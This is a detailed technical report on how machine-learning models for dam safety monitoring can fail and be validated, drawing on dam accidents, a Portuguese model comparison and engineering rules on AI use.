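| From December 2004 | The contractor changed the backup program, and somebody raised the probes | Compare the probes' heights with the lowest part of the wall, and test the whole system after each change |
| 25 September 2005 | Wind-driven waves crossed the wall, but the backup probes gave no signal | Find out why the probes stayed dry |
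| 30 September 2005 | Staff measured the probes at 18 cm and 10 cm below the wall beside them | Use the survey from November 2004, which had found the lower section |
| 3–7 October 2005 | Staff found the sensor pipe bent and knew that it made the readings too low | Stop filling the reservoir until the pipe is fixed, or check the level by eye during every filling |
| 13 December, 05:50 | A separate pressure gauge at the power station indicated a level 1.3 m higher | Compare the two readings after each filling |
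| 13 December, 23:20 | The level reading fell 46 cm in a minute while both pumps were running | Raise an alarm when the level changes at an implausible rate |

AmerenUE responded in October by lowering the automatic pump limit by 61 cm, which would have been enough if the pipe had stopped moving. Staff checked the level by eye only once a week and postponed the repair until spring. Every foot of water meant more electricity to sell, and the Southeast Missourian's *Report shows Ameren Corp. moved alarm gauges before dam collapse* reports that the plant's superintendent later told police he had felt pressure from his bosses after lowering the level.

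The height of the probes mattered more than the changes to the program. At their original heights, the probes would have stopped the last pump when the water was about 22 cm below the wall's low point, even with the 60-second delay and the rule that both had to be wet. FERC calculated that letting either probe stop the pump after 10 seconds would have kept about 9 cm of water from going over the wall, but the low section would already have been overflowing by then.

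Agreement between instruments can be misleading. All three level sensors were in the same pipe, so they rose together. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several safeguards at once. The operator who stopped the last pump relied on the same reading as the software, so human control was no safer a check.

A machine-learning model that relied on the same level reading would also have been wrong. AmerenUE's first correction resembles carelessly refitting a model. In September, staff removed one sensor that disagreed with the other two and added 12 cm to their average. This brought the display closer to the level observed that day, but the pipe kept moving.

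However, none of the systems at Taum Sauk learned from data, and a simple behaviour model might have prevented the accident. On the last night, two pumps should have raised the water level by about 90 cm in 20 minutes, but the indicated level rose by only 35 cm. Software that compared the two figures could have raised an alarm more than five hours before the overflow. Checking the reservoir sensors against the power-station gauge would have needed a slightly better model, because the difference between their readings changed with the water temperature over the year. In winter the readings normally agreed, so a gap of 1.3 m in December was a clear warning.

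### Sayano-Shushenskaya: a turbine that kept running

On 17 August 2009, the bolts holding down the cover of Unit 2 broke at the Sayano-Shushenskaya hydropower plant in Siberia. The head of Rostekhnadzor, Russia's industrial safety regulator, said a 1,500-ton part of the unit flew 14 m into the air (Claims Journal, 2009). Water flooded the powerhouse and killed 75 people, but the dam survived.

Rostekhnadzor blamed poor maintenance and metal fatigue in the bolts caused by strong vibration. The Investigative Committee of Russia, which handled the criminal case, says a turbine bearing's vibration reached 840 microns, more than five times the permitted 160. It accused plant staff of letting the unit run in this condition for a long time and of failing to fix it during repairs from January to March 2009.

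Critics have questioned whether the sensor behind the 840-micron figure was working properly. The broken bolts don't settle this, because fatigue builds up over many cycles of loading. It is evidence of past strain but not of how strongly the turbine was shaking that morning. IAHR (2020), an international association of water engineers, notes that Rostekhnadzor's report did not explain the large upward force needed to cause the damage, and that the regulator withdrew the report a few months later. According to Science First Hand's *The Symphony of Catastrophes*, the source of the extra loads on the turbine was never established. Siberian geophysicists used recordings from a nearby earthquake station, which did not depend on the plant's sensors.

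Whether or not the sensor was right, the turbine should have stayed off until someone had checked it, because either the turbine was dangerous or the staff had no reliable reading from that bearing. A technician could have looked at the sensor's output with the turbine stopped, when it should be close to zero, or measured the vibration with a portable instrument.

Automatic control may have added to the strain. Water Power Magazine reports that the plant's output swung between 2,800 and 4,400 MW on the night before the accident, after a fire at another plant. Unit 2 had a new automated load-sharing system and took the largest swings. An AI system that divides power between turbines could likewise overload a weak turbine if the system's inputs don't include the turbine's condition.

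A condition-monitoring model trained on months of heavy vibration at Unit 2 might have classified it as normal, whereas a fixed limit of 160 microns would have flagged it. But according to prosecutors, staff already had a warning and kept the turbine running, a problem that a better model would not have solved.

### Braskereidfoss: alarms that nobody noticed

Braskereidfoss, a hydropower dam on Norway's Glomma river, failed on 9 August 2023 during Storm Hans. Its three large floodgates needed a command from an operations centre in Lillehammer or from someone at the dam, although early accounts described automatic gates that had failed to open. The consultancy DNV investigated for the owner and found no technical fault behind the failure to open them. Its findings are in Hafslund Eco Vannkraft's *Investigation of adverse event at Braskereidfoss Dam, Våler Municipality* (2023).

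Staff visited the dam at around midnight, spoke to the operations centre and left for other sites. The floodgates were then 15% to 20% open. Nobody moved them again, although the river's flow was rising by about 150 cubic metres a second every hour, nearly twice as fast as in a typical spring flood. The one gate on automatic control opened fully, but it was too small to keep up.

Several alarms warned of the rising water during the night. The operators were dealing with critical situations elsewhere and did not notice these alarms among the many others they received. DNV also found that the alarms for high and critically high water were poorly defined. Under the shift system, operators worked two 16-hour shifts with only eight hours of rest between them.

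At about 05:20 the recorded water level stopped rising, although the river was still rising. Water was overflowing the tank that held the gauge, so the gauge could not register any further increase. The last valid reading was about 24 cm below the top of the gated dam.

The centre contacted local staff at about 06:20. When they arrived 25 minutes later, water was pouring over the floodgates. The staff could not open the gates because water had disabled the motors, a risk identified in a 1992 safety study. The embankment beside the power station failed at 16:30, but nobody was hurt.

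The owner's risk analysis had counted the dam's several gates as protection against the failure of any one of them. Having several gates helps if one jams, but not if the large gates all depend on an operator who is busy with something else. Alarms had once also gone to an on-call worker at home, by pager and later by text message, but the owner ended this in 2004 or 2005, when the operations centre became staffed around the clock. An owner who installs AI monitoring could make the same mistake by removing an older alarm that would still work when the new system failed.

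Past experience was also misleading. Hafslund Eco Vannkraft reported good experience with the gates, and the dam had withstood a major flood in 1995. *Past successful dam performance does not guarantee future successful performance* warns that years of operation without incidents can hide weaknesses that appear only under a particular sequence of events.

The flattened gauge is the closest parallel to a machine-learning failure, because a model using the gauge's data would have treated the level as steady at the most dangerous time. The main problem, though, was that people missed correct alarms. An AI system that ranked the alarms by urgency might have helped, but one that only added more alarms would have made the operators' job harder.

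DNV recommended sending critical warnings directly to the staff on duty and adding an automatic backup that opens the floodgates when the water gets too high and the centre does not act. Automatic gates carry risks too. Norway's dam regulator, NVE, reports in *Melding om ulykker og uønskede hendelser ved vassdragsanlegg 2023* that lightning caused a gate to open fully at two dams, which could endanger people downstream on a calm river. At another dam, the power grid failed and a faulty switch kept the backup generator from connecting.

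### Brumadinho: a warning found after the collapse

The Brumadinho dam in Brazil held back waste from an iron ore mine owned by Vale. It collapsed on 25 January 2019 and killed about 270 people. Vale's lawyers commissioned a panel of four engineers, led by Peter Robertson, which reported in December 2019 that the dam had shown no apparent signs of distress before it failed. The waste had suddenly lost its strength and begun to flow like a liquid. The panel studied satellite radar data and found that the dam's face had been moving by less than 36 mm a year. It concluded that this movement was consistent with slow settlement and was not enough on its own to indicate that the dam was about to fail.

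Stephen Grebby and colleagues disagreed in a 2021 paper, *Advanced analysis of satellite data reveals ground deformation precursors to the Brumadinho Tailings Dam collapse*. They used a radar method that gets more measurements from vegetated surfaces. They concluded that parts of the dam had moved in ways that settlement did not explain, and that the timing of the collapse would have been foreseeable.

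The two findings are partly compatible. An inspector cannot see a movement of a few millimetres, so a lack of visible signs does not rule out a signal in the radar data. The findings conflict on whether anyone could have recognised that signal as a warning at the time.

Predictions of this kind commonly use the inverse-velocity method. As a slope accelerates towards failure, its speed $v$ rises and $1/v$ falls, often along a roughly straight line:

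$$\frac{1}{v} = k\,(t_f - t)$$

Here $t$ is the time, $k$ is a constant fitted to the data and $t_f$ is the predicted time of failure, when the line reaches zero. Suppose that on day 0 a point on a dam moves at 0.1 mm a day, close to the panel's upper figure, so $1/v$ is 10. If the speed has risen to 0.167 mm a day by day 24, $1/v$ has fallen to 6 and the line reaches zero on day 60. If the second speed is really 0.143 mm a day, the predicted date moves to day 80, and if it is 0.2 mm a day, the date moves to day 48.

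Over the 12 days between two satellite passes, these differences in speed add up to less than half a millimetre of movement. Combining more passes reduces the error but delays any warning.

Warning signs are much easier to find after a collapse, because researchers know which dam failed and roughly where and when. They can look for points on the dam whose movement accelerated and choose the date from which to fit a line. Even when made in good faith, these choices can make noise look like a pattern. For example, if 20 patches of a sound dam each have an independent 5% chance of appearing to accelerate, there is a 64% chance that at least one will.

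A study of one failed dam also cannot measure how often a method gives false alarms. If an agency applied the same method to 1,000 tailings dams and each had one false alarm every ten years, the agency would get about 100 false alarms a year, perhaps in a year with no collapses. To find out how useful the method is, researchers would have to fix its rules in advance and apply them to many dams, including sound ones, without knowing which had failed.

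This problem applies directly to machine learning, because researchers can tune a model until it "predicts" a known accident. The physical details of Brumadinho are less relevant to most dams that store water, because its builders raised it in stages, partly on top of the loose, wet waste it held back. But loose soil in an old embankment or its foundation can also liquefy. When a dam fails this suddenly, even a good model may have little unusual movement to detect.

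### How a false "normal" could delay an evacuation

In the usual sequence described in *The study of past dam failures and incidents is essential*, an unsuccessful attempt to intervene comes just before the breach. A false "normal" would do its harm at that stage, while there was still time to act. The example below is invented, but most of its steps resemble problems described above or in the earlier tests of models.

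An embankment dam stands above a small town that takes three hours to evacuate. Water from a breach would arrive in 40 minutes. For eight months, seepage has been carrying soil out of the foundation, and the flow at the weir has slowly grown. In January an engineer refits the behaviour model to the latest readings, so the extra leakage now counts as normal. The model's limit for the current conditions has risen from 26 to 32 litres a minute.

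On a Friday evening in spring, heavy rain raises the reservoir above its previous record. The software detects unfamiliar conditions and widens the warning band to avoid false alarms, which increases the upper limit to 45 litres a minute. At 20:00 the flow at the weir is 38 litres a minute, which is below the limit, so the display shows green.

At the same time, a technician at the foot of the dam notices that the seepage is cloudy and calls the duty engineer. The engineer, who has two other dams to watch, looks at the display and sees that every reading is normal. The engineer decides that the rain has probably washed mud into the drain and asks the technician to look again in the morning.

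By 23:00 the flow has exceeded the weir sensor's range, so the reading stays at 44 and the display remains green. At 02:00 a resident reports a hole in the dam's slope. The engineer confirms it, and the owner warns the authorities at 02:30. The dam breaches at 04:30, and the water reaches the town at 05:10, when the evacuation needs another 20 minutes.

The model's error alone was not enough to cause this. The cloudy water was a direct sign of internal erosion that was not in the model's data. If the engineer had gone to the dam at 20:00 and the owner had given the warning by 22:00, the town would have been empty by 01:00, more than four hours before the water arrived.

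## How engineers verify and validate a model

Before engineers rely on a behaviour model, they need to check both whether the program works as intended and whether its predictions are accurate enough for the decisions based on them, because a model can pass one check and fail the other.

### Three checks on one dam

Verification means checking that the software and data processing meet their specification. Validation means checking against fresh evidence that the output is accurate enough for its intended use. *Verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification (VVUQ) in structural analysis of concrete dams* (Salamon and Hariri-Ardebili, 2024) repeats the engineer Roache's summary that verification is solving the equations right and validation is solving the right equations. Calibration means fitting the model's parameters to measurements.

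Not everyone uses these terms this way. In a 1994 ICOLD bulletin, "validation" means showing that software gives the correct answer to a computational problem, which is closer to verification. The bulletin uses "justification" for showing that a model behaves like the real structure. An owner who is told that a program is validated should ask which meaning applies.

Engineers built the 18.2 m Stevenson Creek arch dam as an experiment and tested it in 1926, so its measurements are useful for checking models. Salamon and Robbe later modelled it with three computer programs. Two of the programs agreed well when they used similar elements and the same kind of foundation. This is partial verification, since two programs can share a mistake. Salamon and Robbe then lowered the concrete's stiffness in the models from 20 to 15 gigapascals to match the largest displacement measured along the dam's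 central section. The calibrated models matched that displacement but still disagreed significantly with the measurements at the crest. Measurement errors or some feature missing from the models could explain the difference.

The models largely passed verification and were calibrated successfully, but they failed validation at the crest. Their match with the largest displacement does not show that they are accurate, because the engineers had adjusted the concrete's properties in the models to produce that match. An engineer could not use these models to set a warning threshold for the crest, even if the programs agreed closely with each other.

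A model can fail verification even when its physical assumptions are sound. Salamon and Hariri-Ardebili describe a simulated pulse travelling through a block of rock, a problem with a known exact answer. With time steps of 0.001 seconds, the program's result was very close to that answer. Steps of 0.005 and 0.01 seconds gave different results, although the rock and the pulse were the same.

Training a machine-learning model is a form of calibration, so a low training error proves as little as the match at Stevenson Creek.

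### Auditing the data and the code

An owner introducing a machine-learning model can start by checking the data. Technicians can compare automatic readings with manual ones and repeat measurements to see how much they vary. Dam engineers also have to judge whether the structure was sound during the years covered by the training data.

An analyst can audit the code by running it on ten years of artificial readings, generated from a formula with known coefficients plus random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 mm. A correct HST program should recover roughly the same coefficients and leave residuals of about 0.5 mm. If the residuals are much larger, the program may be swapping days and months or matching each reading with the wrong water level. Sign conventions also need checking, because downstream movement is positive in many dam records but negative in the record from Portugal's Salamonde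 Dam, discussed below. A program that mixed the two conventions would report an error of 20 mm for a correct prediction of 10 mm.

### Why the test data must come from later years

The analyst then splits the record by date, for example training on 2000 to 2014 and testing on 2015 to 2019. Testing on a random fifth of the readings instead can make a model look far more accurate than it will be in use, because readings from neighbouring days are nearly the same, so the model is tested on data much like the data it was trained on.

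Suppose a logger reads a pendulum every day, and the dam typically moves 0.1 mm from one day to the next. If the analyst holds back a random 20% of days for testing, about 96% of the test days will have at least one neighbouring day in the training data (1 − 0.2 × 0.2). A program that copied the reading from the nearest training day would usually be wrong by only about 0.1 mm, even though it contains no information about how water or temperature moves the dam. In a test on later years, the same program could only repeat the last training reading, and its error would grow to several millimetres as the seasons changed. A flexible model can benefit from neighbouring days in the same way, even if it isn't given the date, because the water level and temperature also change little overnight.

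Studies in other fields suggest how large the effect can be. *From Sea Surface Height to Velocity* (2026), which predicts ocean currents from hourly data, reports a roughly fivefold overstatement from a random split. In *RainCheck* (2026), a study of rainfall in Bangladesh, a random forest given only calendar information explained 19% of the variation in rainfall amounts under a random split and 8% when tested on later years. The effect is probably smaller for dam readings taken every week or two, because they differ more from one another than hourly readings do.

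Only one of the 40 papers that Salazar and colleagues reviewed split its data at random. Short tests were a more common weakness, since the studies that held data back for testing held back about 10% on average.

Information can still leak from the test years into the model after a split by date. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of data used to detect attacks on industrial control systems, lists several ways this happens, and they apply equally to dams:

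- An input such as a 60-day average water level can span the boundary between training and test data. The analyst can leave a gap of 60 days between them.
- The program may rescale its inputs using the highest and lowest values in the whole record, including the test years. It should use only the training years.
- The analyst may choose the model's settings or warning thresholds by trying them on the test data. A separate block of years between the training and test periods avoids this, provided the analyst uses the final block only once.

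Cross-validation, which leaves out each part of the record in turn, needs the same care. *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) found ten-part cross-validation especially vulnerable to leakage when the analyst built sequences of past readings before splitting the data.

Experts disagree about how many years of training data a model needs. According to Salazar and colleagues, one study got stable results only with ten years of data. Another found that five years was enough for most of the dams in a group, many of which were small and almost always full. The Swiss Committee on Dams asks for at least five yearly cycles. Lombardi estimated that a dam must be 12 years old before a model based on its data works well, since early behaviour may not represent later operation. By that estimate, a data-based model would not be ready during a dam's first years, when failures are most common.

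### Five models at Salamonde Dam

Mata and colleagues applied several of these checks to predictions for Salamonde, a 75 m arch dam in north-western Portugal completed in 1953. They used more than 900 pendulum readings to predict how far a point near the top of the dam moves upstream or downstream. They used the readings from 2000 to 2014 for training and those from 2015 to 2019 for testing.

The researchers used a linear regression of the HST type as a baseline and compared it with a support vector machine, a neural network, a random forest and boosted trees. An owner needs this baseline because a complicated model is harder to explain, and so is hard to justify if it cannot beat a simple one. All five models had the same inputs: the fourth power of the water height and two terms for the time of year. The researchers left out the dam's age because it had no noticeable effect in early fits.

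They first compared each model's predictions with the readings used to train it, as part of what they call historical data validation. They then did predictive validation on the later years. The table gives the mean absolute error in each period and the largest error in the test.

| Model | Training error | Test error | Largest test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 2.12 mm | 1.66 mm | 4.69 mm |
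| Support vector machine | 1.33 mm | 1.84 mm | 7.05 mm |
| Neural network | 1.51 mm | 1.85 mm | 7.44 mm |
| Random forest | 0.84 mm | 1.99 mm | 6.92 mm |
| Boosted trees | 1.81 mm | 1.92 mm | 6.47 mm |

The random forest had the lowest error on the training data and the regression had the highest. The order reversed on the later years, and the random forest's error more than doubled. An owner who chose a model by its training error would have picked the least accurate of the five, although the differences in error on the later years were small.

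The test conditions were relatively easy because the reservoir stayed high throughout the period, and high water was also common in the training data. The regression itself did not become more accurate after 2014. Mata and colleagues expect larger errors from all five models when the water is low. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026), a study of a Canadian ship, also warns that when data are split by date, the test conditions may hardly differ from those in training. The machine-learning models did worse in this easier period, which strengthens the evidence that they had overfitted.

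These results do not show that regression is generally better. The researchers mostly used default settings and few inputs, and they chose a measurement that suits HST. A tuned model with measured temperatures might have performed better than regression.

Percentage errors are misleading for any measurement that passes through zero, such as a dam's displacement from its reference position. At one reading, the regression's prediction was only about 4 mm out, but its error was 560% of the measured displacement because the dam was just 0.7 mm from that position.

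The researchers also looked for a trend in the residuals, because a model without the date as an input should leave slow changes in the dam unexplained. They found a slight drift upstream for all five models. The trend line explained less than 10% of the variation in the residuals, so they drew no conclusion from it.

All five models were judged suitable for interpreting the dam's displacements, but whether a model is also accurate enough to detect damage depends on the size of the movement. If the regression's test residuals followed a normal distribution centred on zero, its mean absolute error of 1.66 mm would correspond to a standard deviation of about 2.1 mm, and an alarm threshold of three standard deviations would be 6.2 mm. No reading in the five test years would have caused a false alarm at that threshold. A single reading would have about a 96% chance of revealing a sudden 10 mm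 shift, but only a 2% chance of revealing a 2 mm shift.

### Checking that the responses make physical sense

A model can be accurate on average and still predict a response to a load that no real dam would show. In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst changes one input, holds the others fixed and checks whether the prediction moves in the right direction by a reasonable amount.

With the regression, an engineer can do this by hand. Its formula for Salamonde, in millimetres with upstream movement positive, is

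$$\hat{y} = 42.1 - 26.4\,H - 12.4\,S - 12.6\,C$$

where $H$ is the fourth power of the water height, $S$ is the sine of the time of year and $C$ its cosine, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Rising water moves the dam downstream by up to 26 mm, which is the right direction. The two seasonal terms combine into a yearly swing of about 18 mm:

$$\sqrt{12.4^2 + 12.6^2} \approx 17.7$$

An engineer can compare both figures with a finite element model or with similar dams.

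For the other models, Mata and colleagues plotted the predicted displacement against water level for the fifteenth day of each month. All of the models predicted that the dam would move downstream as the water rose and would be furthest upstream some time after the hottest months, as expected of concrete that warms slowly. But the tree-based models' curves rose in steps, and some models' July curves, including the neural network's, ran flat, climbed steeply and then bent again. A real dam does not respond like this. The researchers attributed the shape to overfitting, because the training data contained few readings at low water in those months. The support vector machine's curves were smooth and close to the regression's.

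The water stayed high, so the test errors did not reveal these faults. The researchers argue that a model with an odd curve can still be used if its inputs stay within the range of the training data. This is reasonable only if the software enforces that limit. Otherwise, at the first deep drawdown in July, the model will make predictions from the unreliable part of the curve.

Many analysts also make a feature-importance plot, which ranks the inputs by how much the model uses them. A common method is to shuffle one input's values and measure how much worse the predictions become. The plot describes the model and can be a poor guide to what moves the dam. The Salamonde models had the time of year as an input but no temperatures. In an importance plot, much of the movement would therefore appear to come from the time of year, although heat expands the concrete.

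Related inputs cause similar confusion. If two thermometers give almost the same readings, a model may use one and nearly ignore the other, which then looks irrelevant in the plot. If one pendulum helps predict another, the plot will rank it highly, although neither pendulum moves the other. To investigate the cause of a movement, engineers can calculate the movement from the laws of mechanics or look for periods when only one load changed, such as a fast drawdown during a week of steady weather.

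An experienced engineer can reject a curve that bends the wrong way, but nobody can tell by looking at a curve whether the model is accurate to 1 mm or 3 mm, so expert judgement is a weak substitute for measurement. Elmo, in *The risk of confusing model calibration and model validation with model acceptance*, argues that engineers designing structures in rock cannot rely on judgement in place of proper calibration and validation.

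### Extreme loads and artificial damage

Tests on past years don't cover floods larger than any on record. For these, an engineer can compare the machine-learning model with a finite element model, starting with loads for which measurements exist. If both models match the readings to within 1 mm at recorded water levels but differ from each other by 5 mm with the water at the crest, the machine-learning model's valid range ends somewhere in between. The engineer can set the limit at the water level where the difference becomes too large for the intended use.

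The finite element model needs validating too, and its results are least certain when the simulated load damages the dam. Salamon and Hariri-Ardebili report that participants in an ICOLD exercise simulated the same earthquake at Pine Flat Dam in the United States and obtained different patterns of damage. They used different models of how concrete cracks, and their dam elements ranged from 0.5 to 10 m in size. A calculation of how an undamaged dam bends under two more metres of water is much simpler and more trustworthy.

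The next test is whether the system detects problems. The analyst adds known faults to copies of the data from the test years, such as a sudden 2 mm shift, a drift of 1 mm a year or a sensor stuck at one value. Ideally, a colleague inserts them at dates the model's builder doesn't know. The test should include the thresholds and the yearly refit, because refitting may hide a drift that the first model detects. For each fault, the analyst records how often the system detected it and how long that took.

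Faults based on a real failure mode make a better test than arbitrary shifts. Salazar and colleagues describe an earlier method by Mata's group, which starts from the dam's most probable failure mode. Engineers simulate the dam's response in normal and failing conditions, choose the instruments that best separate the two, and build a rule that labels new readings as normal or as the start of a failure. The result depends on choosing the right failure mode and simulating it accurately.

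### Running the model beside existing practice

A model that passes these tests should still run for at least a full year without influencing decisions. A trial from April to September, for example, would include no winter. During the trial, the owner continues to rely on existing thresholds and inspections while the software records each new prediction. Ideally, an engineer assesses each unusual reading before looking at the new model's output. The owner can then compare two independent assessments and investigate every disagreement.

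Engineers can find false alarms, missing data and confusing displays in a trial of this kind, but they learn little about whether the model misses damage unless the dam develops some during the trial. The owner should also decide in advance what counts as success, for example no more than two false alarms a month, because they may be tempted to relax the standard after spending a year on the trial. The older model can stay in service even after a successful trial. Mata and colleagues note that engineers who use machine learning have often adopted it as a backup to traditional models, and they strongly recommend comparing more than one model.

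Validation does not last indefinitely. Mata and colleagues put a model's useful life at anywhere from a couple of months to several years, and they call for new checks whenever the model or the dam changes. Three events should prompt a review:

- **An unusual load.** Engineers compare the predictions with the readings taken during the event, and they inspect the dam even if the two agree.
- **A repair or nearby construction.** New drains or a tunnel close to the dam can change its response.
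- **A refit.** The latest years have now moved into the training data and can no longer serve as a test. The engineer can run the old and new models on the same loads. If the old one predicts 20 mm for a full reservoir in February and the new one predicts 22 mm, somebody should explain the extra 2 mm before the new model goes into service.

### How many real failures a test would need

Owners would most like to know how often a model would miss a developing failure. Suppose a model misses 5% of them. The chance that it detects $n$ independent cases in a row is $0.95^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the true miss rate is below 5%, an owner needs a run of successes that would have no more than a 5% chance of occurring at that rate:

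$$0.95^{58} \approx 0.051, \qquad 0.95^{59} \approx 0.048$$

The model must therefore detect 59 real cases without a miss. If it misses one, the test needs 93 cases in total. Detecting ten cases out of ten is still consistent with a miss rate of up to 26%.

Dams fail too rarely to provide that many cases. At the recent rate on ICOLD's list, collecting 59 failures would take about 27 years, even if every one happened at a well-instrumented dam whose owner released the data. About a third of the failures on the full list involve internal erosion, so collecting 59 internal erosion failures would take around 80 years. The cases would also have to resemble the dam in question, and the analyst could not have used any of them to tune the model.

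Simulated failures do not make up for the shortage of real ones. An analyst can produce 59 in an afternoon, but if they all come from one finite element model, they share its assumptions and are not independent. Near misses are more promising, because engineers probably prevent more failures than occur. If owners shared records of leaks and slides repaired in time, researchers could test models on real damage. Some of those dams would not have failed even without repairs, though, so the tests would measure how well a model detects damage serious enough to repair rather than how well it predicts failure.

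False alarms are much easier to measure than misses, since every year at a sound dam provides new evidence about them. An owner can therefore know a model's false-alarm rate fairly well while knowing hardly anything about its miss rate, which makes it tempting to widen the thresholds until the false alarms stop.

### What to write down

The results of these checks are useful only if the engineer on duty can find them. ICOLD's *Guidelines for Use of Numerical Models in Dam Engineering* (2013) advise engineers to define the expected results clearly before they start, so the validation record can begin with the model's purpose. The example below is invented but uses the published results for the regression at Salamonde.

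| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Detect sudden shifts of about 10 mm or more at one point near the top of the dam. Not for leakage, uplift or slow drift. |
| Valid range of loads | Combinations of water level and season that occurred from 2000 to 2014. Low water in winter is excluded because there are too few readings. |
| Test result | Mean absolute error of 1.66 mm from 2015 to 2019, with the reservoir high throughout. |
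| Known blind spots | Shifts of 2 mm; extra movement in heat waves; damage that does not move this point. Miss rate for real failures unknown. |
| Person responsible | A named dam engineer, with a deputy, who approves every refit and can withdraw the model from service. |
| Action when out of range | The display shows "no valid prediction". The duty engineer repeats the reading, compares it with the prepared finite element results and sends someone to inspect the dam. |

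The software should do the first part of that last action automatically. If the display stays green when the water passes the highest level in the training data, the duty engineer may never think to open the record.

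## Professional duties, regulation and AI-written reports

A validation record can name the engineer responsible for a model without showing that the engineer checked its output. Suppose a safety report gives the water pressure under a dam as 20 kilopascals, when the gauge read 20 pounds per square inch, about seven times as much. An engineer signs the report, and the owner takes no action. If the dam later slides, a court may decide who is legally liable for the damage, and a licensing board may decide whether the engineer breached a professional duty. Only a technical check of the report against the gauge could have corrected the figure in time.

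Liability, duty and checking can each exist without the others, though people often treat them as one thing. An owner may be liable for an error that no careful engineer could have found. An engineer can sign a report without reading it, and an unlicensed analyst can spot a wrong unit in it.

### What an engineer's signature means

In the United States, each state licenses professional engineers, who sign and seal their reports and plans. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) code of ethics forbids engineers to sign documents that were not prepared under their direction and control. Licensing law has a related standard called responsible charge. NSPE's ethics opinion *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* quotes the society's definition of the term, which requires active engagement in the work from conception to completion. The engineer must make the engineering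 decisions personally or supervise the people who make them. Reviewing finished drawings is not enough if the engineer took no part in developing them.

North Carolina's rule is more specific. According to NCDOT's *Ethics Program 2026* (2026), course material from the state's transport department, engineers must have full professional knowledge of the work, know its limitations, be able to answer questions about it, and have the authority to change or reject it. The state's licensing board, the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors, applied these duties to AI in July 2025. Its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) hold engineers fully responsible however much AI contributed, and require them to keep records, including the AI system's input data and output, to demonstrate responsible charge.

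These rules are hard to apply to a behaviour model, because a dam engineer who buys one has usually not written the algorithm. But the engineer can choose the training years, inputs and warning thresholds, set the valid range of loads, and approve each refit. An engineer who has made these decisions can answer most questions about a prediction, unlike one who sees only a green light on a vendor's display. None of these texts mentions dam monitoring, so it is uncertain how a licensing board would judge either engineer.

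### What the professional societies say about AI

In *Policy Statement 573*, adopted in July 2024, the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) holds that civil engineers must keep responsibility for planning, design, construction, operation and maintenance, and for protecting the public. It also holds that AI cannot replace a licensed engineer's professional judgement and cannot be held accountable. The short statement does not cover how engineers should review AI output or whether they should disclose their use of AI.

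Accountability is a good reason to name a responsible person. A licensing board can restrict an engineer's practice or require another examination, but it can do neither to a neural network. Naming an engineer establishes who answers for an error, but it is not evidence that the engineer will find one.

NSPE's opinion in Case 24-2 concerns a fictional environmental engineer, Engineer A, whose usual reviewer had retired. Engineer A used unfamiliar AI software to draft a report on a groundwater contaminant and to prepare plans for groundwater infrastructure at the same site. For the report, Engineer A checked key facts against journal articles and searched for copied phrases. Engineer A gave the plans only a cursory review, and the client found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features that local regulations required.

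NSPE's ethics board considered the report's text adequately checked, but it faulted Engineer A for leaving out technical citations and for uploading the client's data without permission, which it treated as equivalent to making the data public. A dam engineer who pastes an owner's inspection records into a public chatbot could breach the same duty. The board's criticism of the plans was more serious, because Engineer A had sealed them without keeping responsible charge. It wrote that AI-generated technical work needs at least as much scrutiny as human work, and it compared the software to an engineering intern. The engineer should set guidelines and constraints beforehand, then challenge and understand the result before accepting it.

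Under NSPE's definition, reviewing a finished document does not amount to responsible charge, but the board's opinion accepted an AI-drafted report because Engineer A had reviewed it thoroughly. This may be because Engineer A was involved before the draft existed, having observed the site for over a year and supplied the data.

The board is also inconsistent about disclosure. It writes in its discussion that AI had shaped the documents enough to warrant disclosure under the code's rule on giving credit, but it concludes that there is no professional or ethical obligation to tell the client unless the contract requires it. It recommends only considering disclosure when AI plays a significant role. The case for disclosure seems stronger in a dam safety report, because a reviewer who knows that software drafted a passage can look for invented references.

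NSPE warns on its *Board of Ethical Review Cases* page that the Board's opinions are not legal advice, so an engineer who follows one may still be liable. In a separate position statement, NSPE argues that people who design, deploy or oversee AI that directly affects public safety should meet the standards of professional licensure. This would include developers of dam-monitoring models, who may not be engineers.

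### Who must review a dam

Outside engineers have had to inspect hydropower dams licensed by FERC, the US regulator, for safety at least every five years since 1965, according to FERC's *Safety of Water Power Projects and Project Works* (2022). Hydro Leader reports that since the 2022 revision, the inspections have alternated between a periodic inspection and a more thorough comprehensive assessment, so each type takes place every ten years.

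*Review, Inspection, and Assessment by Independent Consultant* (eCFR, 2022) contains the current rules, known as Part 12D. They cover projects with a dam more than 10 m high, a reservoir of more than 2.5 million cubic metres or a high hazard potential. The lead consultant must be a licensed professional engineer with at least ten years of experience in dams, and must not have been the owner's employee in the previous two years. FERC approves the team in advance, and no member may review their own earlier work.

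In a periodic inspection, the team examines the accessible parts of the dam, reviews the instruments and their data, and assesses whether any failure mode is developing. A comprehensive assessment adds a risk analysis and a detailed review of the calculations behind the dam's safety. The team must evaluate the assumptions and methods, and make new calculations to verify them if necessary. Each responsible consultant signs and seals the report, which must record any disagreement between consultants.

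The sections that set out these duties do not mention AI, but they could still restrict its use. If the team cannot review an existing analysis of the dam's stability or flood capacity, it must recommend that the owner complete a new one. A vendor that refused to explain its model could therefore cost the owner a lot of money. The rule also covers any other analysis relevant to safety, but it is less clear whether that includes a model that only predicts pendulum readings. The inspections take place only every five years, so the owner's staff still have to check predictions daily.

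India's Dam Safety Act 2021 also requires human review, with dam owners commissioning comprehensive evaluations from independent panels of experts. Hindustan Times reports that the evaluations cover structural monitoring, emergency planning, the consequences of a dam break and the areas that would flood. The National Dam Safety Authority has made the research station in Pune a nodal agency for this work, and the station has received more than 45 proposals from states and organisations seeking technical support.

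The Act does not appear to address AI, so the station's planned AI tools for flood forecasting and landslide monitoring would come under the general duties to evaluate and monitor dams. The station has also developed facilities for calibrating dam instruments, and the state of Maharashtra wants help testing and certifying the instruments at about 230 dams. That work could improve AI predictions more than a rule about AI would, because any model's predictions are less reliable when the readings it uses are wrong.

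### When the EU AI Act would cover a dam

The EU AI Act places its strictest duties on AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. These include safety components in the management and operation of critical infrastructure, including the supply of water and electricity. A hydropower plant supplies electricity and a drinking-water reservoir supplies water, but a dam used only for flood control does not clearly supply either.

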